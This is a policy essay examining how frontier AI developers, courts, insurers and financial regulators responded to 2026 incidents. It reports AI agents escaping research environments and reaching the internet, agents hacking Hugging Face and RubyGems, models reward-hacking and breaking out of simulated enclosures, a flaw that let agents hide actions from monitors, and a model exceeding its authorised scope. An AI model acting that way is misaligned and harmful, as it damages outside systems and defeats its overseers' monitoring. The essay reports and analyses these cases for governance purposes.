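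OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company next stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer and restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that some smaller-scale training and work on customer products were under way when OpenAI announced these measures on 18 August, but many other research workloads were still on hold.

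OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure. It did estimate that ongoing monitoring of its models for dangerous behaviour takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running those models. A competitor that skipped this monitoring could use that computing power for research or customers, so the precaution creates the kind of competitive disadvantage that the race models assume.

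OpenAI paused a second time in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws that remained after the August work.

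OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. Outsiders have confirmed only part of this progress. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

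OpenAI also cancelled the October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The cancellation probably cost more than a short training delay, since a shelved model earns no revenue from the public. But customers would also have had reason to avoid an agent that exceeds its permissions, so the decision may have been partly ordinary quality control.

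During tests of hacking ability, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside tester's environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones. It also stopped for several weeks using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, in which models practise tasks. By the end of August it had resumed the evaluations and most of the training.

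Some of Anthropic's costly decisions came before those incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview, which had begun to reward-hack, or earn rewards without doing the assigned task. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

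Anthropic later tested whether such flaws matter. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, then gave it simulated cybersecurity tasks. The model tended to break out of its simulated enclosure and attack other simulated systems. Several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. This suggests that the spring clean-up improved safety somewhat, although Anthropic ran the experiment itself and says flawed environments are not the only cause of such behaviour.

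### Pledges that gave way

Over the same months, developers weakened their written promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches safeguards to a model's capabilities, had included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional pledge. Under the new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

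That condition makes sense in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm with a small lead does better by racing if its rival keeps racing. But the condition removes the commitment when competition is closest, which is when the temptation to cut corners is strongest.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. The four companies had also gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses. Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and lost a Pentagon contract for refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model.

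OpenAI and Anthropic both weakened a pledge and still paused within months. They also responded differently to similar dangers. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models did not require one if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) called this something of a role reversal.

A discretionary pause may protect the public just as well as a promised one while it lasts, but rivals cannot count on it. A clear public pledge could lead companies to expect restraint from one another. If the pledge depends on who is ahead, each company has to guess whether the others will hold back.

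### Calls to slow down together

Developers say they want coordination. By the summer of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having an option to slow or pause frontier development. The Future of Life Institute objected that these calls were heavily conditional. Several well-resourced companies in different countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms, and no company offered to go first. The proposals also left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

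Anthropic said in an August post that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter calling for greater coordination on pace. The company itself called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" as soon as possible. "Lawful" probably refers to competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals and could put companies at legal risk if they privately agreed to slow down.

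In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers take in outside evaluators, that the industry then coordinate the pace of progress, and that cooperation then extend globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). A commitment to embed evaluators is more useful than a general call for restraint because it could shorten the detection lag that Fudenberg and Koh describe.

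Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His example shows that a company can delay a product without an agreement among developers, but not that companies would delay for long enough when most of the benefit goes to outsiders.

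It is hard to judge how sincere these calls to slow down are. A company that says it will slow down only if everyone else does may mean it, since a common rule would remove its fear of falling behind. But a company with no intention of slowing down could say the same thing and get credit for caution, knowing that its conditions were unlikely to be met. One test is whether a company supports rules that would bind it. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI reassured the public about safety while their commercial conduct and positions on legislation conflicted with those reassurances.

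### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign.

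The accord is one page long and describes four layers of control. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to prevent them from hacking other systems. An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator each check that this monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

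None of this is legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". The text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method. Companies could therefore claim to have complied whether their audits were demanding or easy.

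Wang and colleagues had recommended that voluntary commitments be precise, suited to each signatory's business, and open to public verification. The new accord's outside auditor is a clear improvement on the 2023 commitments, which included no way to monitor whether companies kept them. But the accord calls for "robust" controls without defining the word, and its terms are the same for Nvidia, mainly a chip maker, as for companies that mainly build models. The auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the findings. As Gan pointed out, the accord also sets no limit on speed.

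Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, contrasts the accord's "self-policing" with a June order that set up voluntary government review of frontier models before release. The accord leaves checking to the companies and to auditors they work with, who may want to keep them as clients.

More than two months after the signing, there was little to assess. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials met the companies on 3 December and agreed dates for the first steps. By 31 December the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for their controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. Outsiders will easily see whether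 all six companies have named an auditor, but will find it much harder to learn what the auditor was allowed to examine.

Supporters of regulation doubt that such arrangements are enough. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits of all frontier developers, told AP in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that models become harder to oversee as they grow more powerful. If that is right, fixed internal checks would become less effective over time even if every company carried them out in good faith. Anthropic has already had this problem, saying that its pre-release auditing failed to warn it of misalignment as severe as that revealed by its summer incidents.

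### What the pauses prove

OpenAI twice stopped valuable training and presented both pauses as its own decisions. This rules out the most pessimistic version of the race argument, in which no developer ever slows down unless its rivals do, but it is consistent with the more careful versions. In Gan's model, even a racing lab accepts a delay that removes enough danger, and a few weeks of security work after the attack on Hugging Face may well have done so. Both pauses were short and partial, so they provide little evidence about whether a developer would accept a delay of a year.

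OpenAI paid for wider monitoring only after its models had harmed another company, so it is difficult to credit the market for the change. Before July, it closely monitored the work it considered most dangerous, but not every training run or internal use in which models had access to tools. Ordinary competition had not led it to do more, perhaps because it undervalued a precaution that mostly protected outsiders, or perhaps because it underestimated the risk.

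OpenAI and Anthropic also faced other growing pressures. In June the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to suspend a newly released model. By August some members of Congress were promoting an AI Kill Switch Act, according to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Both companies were also preparing to go public, which gave them reason to avoid long delays and further scandals. Fear of new rules, of investors' reactions and of another accident could each have led to the same decision to pause. In their accounts of the pauses, both companies cite security and alignment and do not mention losing customers.

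OpenAI restrained itself at least once without waiting for a public scandal. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to an internal model built for long tasks after limited use revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. Anthropic's February rollback and April freeze also came before its July incidents. These cases are better evidence that developers will act without outside pressure. But a model that cheats or ignores instructions is a worse product, and tighter security protects a developer's own weights from theft. Profit alone could justify much of this work, so these cases don't show what a company would do solely to protect outsiders.

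The public record is also selective, because it consists mostly of pauses that companies chose to announce. Outsiders don't know how often staff raised a concern and training continued anyway. Anthropic gives one small example, in which its reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about training environments as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

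A good test of market discipline would be a costly precaution against a danger to outsiders, taken before any accident and without a government threatening to act. None of the 2026 pauses clearly meets that description. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms differs from the pauses because the government was pushing for fewer restrictions, and the company lost a contract by keeping them. The refusal looks more like conviction than profit-seeking, although it may also have earned Anthropic goodwill among its staff and other customers.

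## Can lawsuits and insurance make developers pay for the harm they cause?

Under tort law, a court can make a developer pay people it harms, even if they have no contract with it. A developer that expects to pay has a reason to prevent the harm. In the earlier example, a developer that bore only 10% of a $500 billion loss would not buy a $1 billion precaution worth $5 billion to society. If it expected to pay for the whole loss, it would buy the precaution without a regulator ordering it to.

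The Trump administration favours this approach. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Bessent also told lawmakers he opposed giving AI labs a "liability exemption", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026). On 9 October 2026 the administration's new AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy all the resulting harm, but did not specify what would happen to those that didn't.

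### Negligence and strict liability

To win a negligence claim, a victim must generally show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused an injury that the law recognises, as former Federal Trade Commission official Aaron Rieke explained at a panel (Keith, 2026, *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies*). Under strict liability, the company pays whenever its product or activity caused the harm, whether or not it was careless.

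*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) starts from a standard result in the economics of law, that fully informed companies choose the right level of care under various liability rules if courts and markets work perfectly. If a $1 billion precaution would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, a developer subject to a negligence rule buys it to avoid being found negligent, and one subject to strict liability buys it to reduce the damages it expects to pay.

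The two rules differ in how they treat the risk that remains after a developer takes reasonable care. Suppose that risk is a 1% chance of causing the $500 billion loss. The developer would owe nothing under negligence, but under strict liability it would expect to pay $5 billion, and would cancel a project worth only $3 billion to it. Strict liability therefore affects how much dangerous work a company does as well as how carefully it does it. It can also stop worthwhile projects. If this one would also bring $10 billion of benefits to customers and the public, cancelling it would leave society worse off.

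Negligence also depends on which precautions a court can identify. The incident at OpenAI raised questions that a judge could answer with expert help about whether the company had isolated its training environment, monitored its agents and acted quickly enough. A judge could hardly find a company negligent for failing to invent a safer training method, although that might have been the most valuable precaution. Strict liability still gives the company a reason to look for such a method.

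Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told the Los Angeles Times that the owner of a tiger is responsible for leaving its cage unlocked. That would be negligence, but the common law has traditionally gone further and made keepers of wild animals strictly liable, so the tiger's owner would usually pay even if the cage had been properly locked. Whether frontier AI belongs in the same category is an open question.

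### Tracing the harm back to a developer

A victim has to find the right defendant, and each company involved can argue that another one caused the harm. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists the developer, the vendor that turned the model into a product, the business that gave the agent its passwords, and the employee who set it to work. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) adds the cloud provider and notes that open models make it even harder to decide who should pay.

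Existing law often holds the business using the AI responsible. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. Such rules give victims someone to sue, but the business may be unable to fix the model. Contracts can add to the business's burden. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. But contracts can also move the cost back to the provider. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes AI providers offering customers unlimited indemnities to keep up sales. Neither kind of contract binds people who didn't sign it.

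OpenAI built and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and it said they were responsible. It was harder to identify who was behind a May 2026 attack on RubyGems, a software package registry. According to Dickinson Wright, independent researchers later tied that attack to OpenAI's agents, partly because some packages had "oai" in their names. OpenAI said it was investigating. A more careful attacker would be harder to trace because it would leave fewer clues.

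Another problem is that when someone uses a model to hack into a hospital's computers, the developer can argue that the criminal caused the harm. Courts may still hold a company responsible if it should have foreseen the crime, and a developer that has tested its model for hacking ability would struggle to argue that it couldn't have. This could discourage testing, since a developer's own results could become evidence against it. A standard based on what the developer had reason to know, rather than only what it knew, reduces that problem because ignorance would be a weaker defence.

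When an AI agent acts against its developer's wishes, there may be no one who had the intent that hacking laws require. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a victim who loses at least $5,000 sue, but the unauthorised access must have been intentional. Some scholars would instead treat the developer or user like an employer, who is liable for an employee's wrongs. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* objects that an employer is liable in this way only if the employee committed a tort, and an AI agent cannot commit one unless it has a legal duty to breach. A negligence claim avoids this problem because it concerns the company's own conduct.

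### Harm beyond the reach of damages

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Typically, this is a small company with few assets in a dangerous business. Trout finds little evidence that major AI developers are judgment-proof in this traditional sense. They could pay the damages from a break-in at another company, and probably from many such break-ins, so the threat of damages can influence how they manage these risks.

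A catastrophe could cause more harm than a developer can pay for. If a developer worth $500 billion causes $5 trillion of harm, its shareholders can lose at most a tenth of the total. They may pay even less, because the accident could destroy investors' confidence and, with it, the company's value. Trout also describes "charity hazard", in which a company takes less care because it expects the government to rescue it.

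Some harms have no suitable plaintiff. A model that slightly weakens public trust in elections may hurt millions of people without causing any of them a loss large or clear enough to sue over. Future generations cannot sue either, and if AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to bring a case or hear it.

Courts also mostly act after the harm, and they may take years to award damages. A manager who expects to leave the company before then may care little about the award. Judges can issue injunctions, which are orders to do or stop doing something, to prevent further harm. But a judge who uses one to control how a company trains its models is doing a regulator's job without a regulator's technical staff.

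### Lawsuits and bills after the attacks

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and asked the court to bar the company from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails". A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued OpenAI under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws. OpenAI is contesting that suit and points out that it published a technical report, slowed development and held back a model. Hugging Face is not a plaintiff in either case, which shows that others can sue even when the company most directly harmed does not.

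The court rulings so far are narrower than the claims against OpenAI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company proceed. This supports treating AI as a product, but the court did not decide whether the company had to pay. Eastland reports that few precedents establish who pays for damage caused by rogue agents or how careful developers must be.

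Two proposals in Congress would make such cases easier to bring. One is the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. Developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to block offences.

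The bill's standard for developers seems stricter than the one Hawley first suggested. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes an op-ed in which he proposed liability for companies that design agents "in a reckless fashion". Recklessness usually means ignoring a known danger, whereas a company can lack reasonable safeguards through carelessness alone. This seems a sensible test for damages, since it depends on what the developer could have prevented and does not require proof that anyone intended a break-in. It is more troubling for criminal penalties, which the bill also includes. Participants in the Washington panel warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent committed an unlawful act.

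Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. It would clarify developers' liability when their AI agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes both proposals as creating grounds to sue over hacking. They would therefore do little about a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for AI legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

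Other proposals are broader. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would apply product liability law to AI systems and let attorneys general and private parties sue developers over defective designs or missing warnings, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 includes negligence and strict liability claims. Stone (2026), in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, explains that the draft would also apply joint and several liability when developer and deployer both contributed to a harm, so the victim could collect the whole sum from either company, which would then have to recover the other's share. Under the draft, contract terms that unreasonably limit liability would also be unenforceable.

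The opposite approach is to offer developers protection from lawsuits if they accept safeguards. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, calls this the "carrot" and gives outside audits and disclosure as possible conditions. The "stick" is ordinary tort liability, and the "net" is a fund that compensates victims quickly without a finding of fault. Immunity is a reasonable trade only if the safeguards prevent more harm than the threat of lawsuits would. The fund deters carelessness only if developers pay into it according to the risk they pose.

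The European Union's new product liability directive, which applies from December 2026, covers software and eases the burden of proof for people harmed by defective products. But only individuals can claim under it, so a hacked company would have to rely on other laws.

### Charging for a disaster in advance

Some harms could be too large for any company to pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should therefore add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident reveals that a developer had also risked an uninsurable disaster. An AI agent escaping its test environment might justify a large award, but a chatbot inventing a loan condition probably would not.

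An illustrative calculation shows how this could work. A developer worth $500 billion runs a project with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. Since it could pay at most $500 billion, $4.5 trillion would go unpaid, and the expected unpaid harm is $450 million. Suppose the project also has a 5% chance of causing a $100 million accident through the same fault. The punitive award in that smaller case should be

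expected unpaid harm ÷ chance of the smaller accident = $450 million ÷ 0.05 = $9 billion.

Before the project starts, a 5% chance of paying $9 billion is an expected cost of $450 million to the developer, equal to the harm it would otherwise have ignored. The developer would then pay for any precaution that cost less than the amount by which it reduced the combined risk.

American law makes this difficult. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would have them apply without either. The punitive award in the example is also 90 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be constitutional. At nine times the compensation, the award would fall to $900 million, and the developer would take into account only a tenth of the unpaid harm.

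The probabilities are even harder to estimate. If one expert witness puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 1,000, the award would be either $9 billion or $90 billion, and a jury would have no record of past disasters to help it choose. Higher awards would also give developers more reason to conceal small accidents, and the method depends on such accidents happening. If the chance of a small accident were 0.05%, the award would have to be $900 billion, more than the developer could pay. Weil's proposal is therefore most useful for dangers that cause small accidents first, as hacking by AI agents has.

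### Insurers as private regulators

An insurer that will have to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. Trout lists the methods insurers use: setting premiums according to risk, making customers pay the first part of any loss, monitoring their behaviour, requiring safety practices as a condition of cover, refusing claims from customers who broke the terms, and refusing to insure some customers at all. If an insurer offered a developer $50 million off its annual premium for isolating its training systems, the developer would save money that year, whereas a lawsuit might be years away.

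Insurers have done such work before. In the nineteenth century, American boiler insurers inspected the boilers they covered, and fire insurers paid for laboratories that tested electrical equipment. According to Trout, supporters of regulation by insurance also cite insurers that have audited companies, funded safety research and lobbied for stricter government rules. Critics cite insurers that underpriced risks to win business or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

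Insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning a company takes less care because someone else will pay. Safety improves only if the insurer's efforts to reduce risk more than offset this. Trout finds that insurance has more potential to improve safety where a catastrophe would hurt outsiders than where the harm is small or falls on a product's buyers, since markets and liability already encourage care in those cases. Insurers might counter developers' race for market share, their underfunding of safety research that rivals can copy, and their founders' overconfidence.

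Cyber insurance is the closest recent precedent. Tomei and colleagues argue that it encourages companies to improve their security, because insurers charge less for good defences and turn away customers with poor ones. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom Trout cites, looked at the same market and warned in 2025 that liability and insurance could do only a limited amount to make AI safe.

AI may be harder to insure than ordinary cyber risk because many companies depend on the same models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million loss. If the losses are independent, it expects about ten claims a year, costing $100 million. If a single fault could hit all 1,000 at once, the average yearly cost is the same, but the insurer needs $10 billion available for the year it happens. Tomei and colleagues point out that the insurer also has to estimate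 the chance of that fault in systems whose workings nobody fully understands.

Trout therefore doubts that ordinary competition among insurers would achieve much, and proposes making insurance for catastrophic risks compulsory. A single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, would cover the few major developers. It would not have to underprice risks to beat rivals, and could keep the benefit of any safety research it paid for. Trout would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they cover, because they leave the risk with that company and provide no independent check. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance business with an interest in the market's growth, though the company did not fund the research.

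### What insurers cover and exclude

Ordinary AI mistakes can fall under existing policies for technology errors, cyberattacks, professional liability or employment disputes. Some insurers also sell policies written for AI, but others have been withdrawing coverage. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Insurers typically exclude the catastrophic risks that Trout's proposal would cover.

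Developers have struggled to buy enough insurance even for lawsuits already under way. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the amount was much lower. Even the higher figure is 0.06% of the $500 billion loss in the example. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had discussed setting up its own insurance company, known as a captive. A company that insurers refuse to cover still has an incentive to take care because its own money is at stake, but it has no outside insurer checking its precautions.

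### The nuclear model

The panel in Washington discussed compulsory AI insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. When Congress passed it in 1957, private insurers could offer only $60 million of cover for each plant. Operators of large reactors had to buy that much, the government promised another $500 million, and the law capped liability at the $560 million total. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a pool, to which every reactor operator must contribute if an accident costs more than the responsible operator's own insurance covers. By 2024 the insurance and the pool totalled about $16 billion, and Congress would decide how to pay for anything beyond that.

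This arrangement guarantees money for victims and gives operators a reason to watch one another. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the industry set up a body that inspects plants and compares their safety. But insurers have never had to control the danger alone, because a federal regulator licenses and inspects every reactor. The cap also leaves the public with the cost of the worst accidents, which weakens operators' incentive to prevent them.

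A pool for frontier AI would have far fewer members. If six developers each promised $10 billion, the pool would cover $60 billion of a $500 billion loss, and the government would have to pay the other $440 billion. Free public cover would subsidize dangerous work, so the government should charge each developer a fee that rises with the risk it creates. To set that fee, someone would have to inspect the developers' models and safeguards and estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

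If the insurer had to judge this by itself, compulsory cover would act as a private licensing system. A developer that could not get insurance could not operate, so a commercial company would be making a decision with large public consequences. An overly cautious insurer could stop useful work, while one that expected the government to pay for the largest losses could approve work that was too risky.

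## What can existing regulators already do about frontier AI?

Regulators already decide who may run a bank, sell a pacemaker or fly passengers. Few have any authority over companies that train frontier models, but all have authority over companies that might buy those models. A bank's supervisor, for example, can make the bank test and monitor its AI mortgage assistant, and the bank can then pass some of those demands on to the developer as a condition of doing business.

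This arrangement is probably strongest in finance. Bank supervisors are in constant contact with the firms they oversee, and they had rules about mathematical models and outside suppliers long before ChatGPT.

### How bank rules reach a model

Banks have used statistical models for decades to set credit limits and estimate losses, and some have lost heavily by trusting bad ones. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, two American bank supervisors, issued guidance whose approach others have followed. Under it, a bank should check that a model's design suits its purpose, monitor the model in use, and compare its outputs with what actually happens. The people checking the model should not be those who built it, and they should have enough standing to block it. Since May 2024 the Bank of England has applied similar principles to banks that use their own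 models to calculate how much capital they need.

The bank can do much of this for its mortgage assistant. Its staff can ask the assistant thousands of questions with known answers, count the errors, bar it from committing the bank to a rate, and repeat the tests whenever the developer updates the model. But they can't properly check the design, because the developer keeps its training data secret and nobody can fully explain why the model answers as it does. Under the 2011 guidance, banks should rely more on testing the outputs of a model they buy when the seller withholds details. Such testing works well enough for errors about mortgages, but it is less reassuring for faults that appear rarely or for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

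Rules on suppliers give the bank some leverage over the developer. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, a bank's contract for an important technology service must let the bank and its supervisor audit the supplier, and the bank must have a plan for ending the arrangement. In the United States, a 1962 law lets supervisors examine certain services that an outside company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. A supervisor worried about a developer's security can therefore press the bank to obtain improvements or find another supplier. How much the developer will change depends on how much it wants the bank's business. A very large bank may be able to negotiate its own terms, but a small lender will probably have to accept the standard contract.

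Banks must also report serious incidents. American banks must notify their main federal supervisor within 36 hours of determining that a computer-security incident is serious enough to report. Under DORA, a bank must send a first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must then send fuller reports.

These deadlines suit a cyberattack or an outage. If the mortgage assistant gives thousands of customers bad advice while every computer runs normally and no data leaks, the bank may have nothing to report under these rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found this problem in several countries. It reviewed 101 laws, guidance documents, strategies and proposals, as they stood on 30 July 2026, and coded 382 provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited uses and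 incident reporting. Only 27 of the provisions concerned incident reporting, and eight of those sent reports through channels set up for something else, such as financial crime or data breaches. Those channels usually kept their original triggers, so an AI failure that caused no data breach, outage or suspicious transaction might not have to be reported, however severe it was.

Regulators can seek reports of AI-related incidents without a new statute. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority told firms to use its existing reporting channel when they suspect that someone has used generative AI or deepfakes. South Korea's financial guidelines ask firms to immediately report any actual or possible AI incident that could threaten the wider financial system, but the guidelines are voluntary and carry no penalty for failing to report.

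### Powers over critical suppliers

The EU and the UK have also given financial supervisors some direct power over suppliers. Under DORA, European supervisors can designate a technology company as critical if enough of the financial system depends on it. They can then demand documents, inspect its premises and recommend changes. If the company refuses to cooperate with an inquiry, they can charge it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of $36.5 billion, that is up to $1 million a day. The company may reject a recommendation, but as a last resort national supervisors can order banks to stop using its service.

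The first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, had 19 names, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Many banks buy AI models through those cloud companies, so supervisors could examine part of the supply chain without authority over every developer in it.

In the UK, the Treasury designates critical suppliers to the financial sector, and the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversee them. The rules took effect in January 2025. A year later, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated anyone. It wanted the Treasury to designate the main AI and cloud suppliers by the end of 2026, and the two regulators to test how the financial system would cope with an AI-related shock.

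These powers address the risk that many banks depend on the same model and could fail together. They are much less useful when a model works properly and a criminal uses it to hack a bank.

### After Claude Mythos Preview

Finance officials faced that second danger in April 2026. Anthropic had found in internal tests that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could discover software vulnerabilities faster and on a larger scale than any existing tool or human team. According to Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, the company declined to release the model publicly and worked with the federal government to offer it to a small group of vetted companies for defensive use.

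On 7 April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting at the Treasury. Executives from Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo attended, according to FStech's *US treasury secretary Bessent met with top bankers over Anthropic cyber risks*. JPMorgan Chase's Jamie Dimon was invited but could not attend. Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Anthropic's Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions, according to people familiar with the discussions cited in Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). White House adviser Kevin Hassett later confirmed the meeting on television, as Claims Journal reported in *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

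The meeting shows what an existing relationship makes possible. Two officials could gather bankers from most of the country's largest banks within hours without a new rule, partly because many of them were already in Washington. But the warning was private and went to only a handful of banks, although smaller ones may run the same vulnerable software. A week later, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell wrote in *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) that the model's abilities posed risks for all companies. The commentary in the Yale journal proposes a set procedure for such meetings. That seems sensible, since officials otherwise have complete discretion over whom to warn and when.

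The banks also had time to prepare only because Anthropic chose to hold the model back. Bessent and Powell could not have ordered it to do so using the powers of a bank supervisor.

The British authorities acted about five weeks later, and in public. On 15 May the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury published a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. They warned that current frontier models could already do more than a skilled human attacker, at greater speed and scale and lower cost, and that firms which had neglected basic security would become more exposed. In the text on the FCA's website, they ask boards to understand the risk well enough to set strategy, and firms to do the following:

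- repair vulnerabilities faster and in larger numbers, with automation where appropriate;
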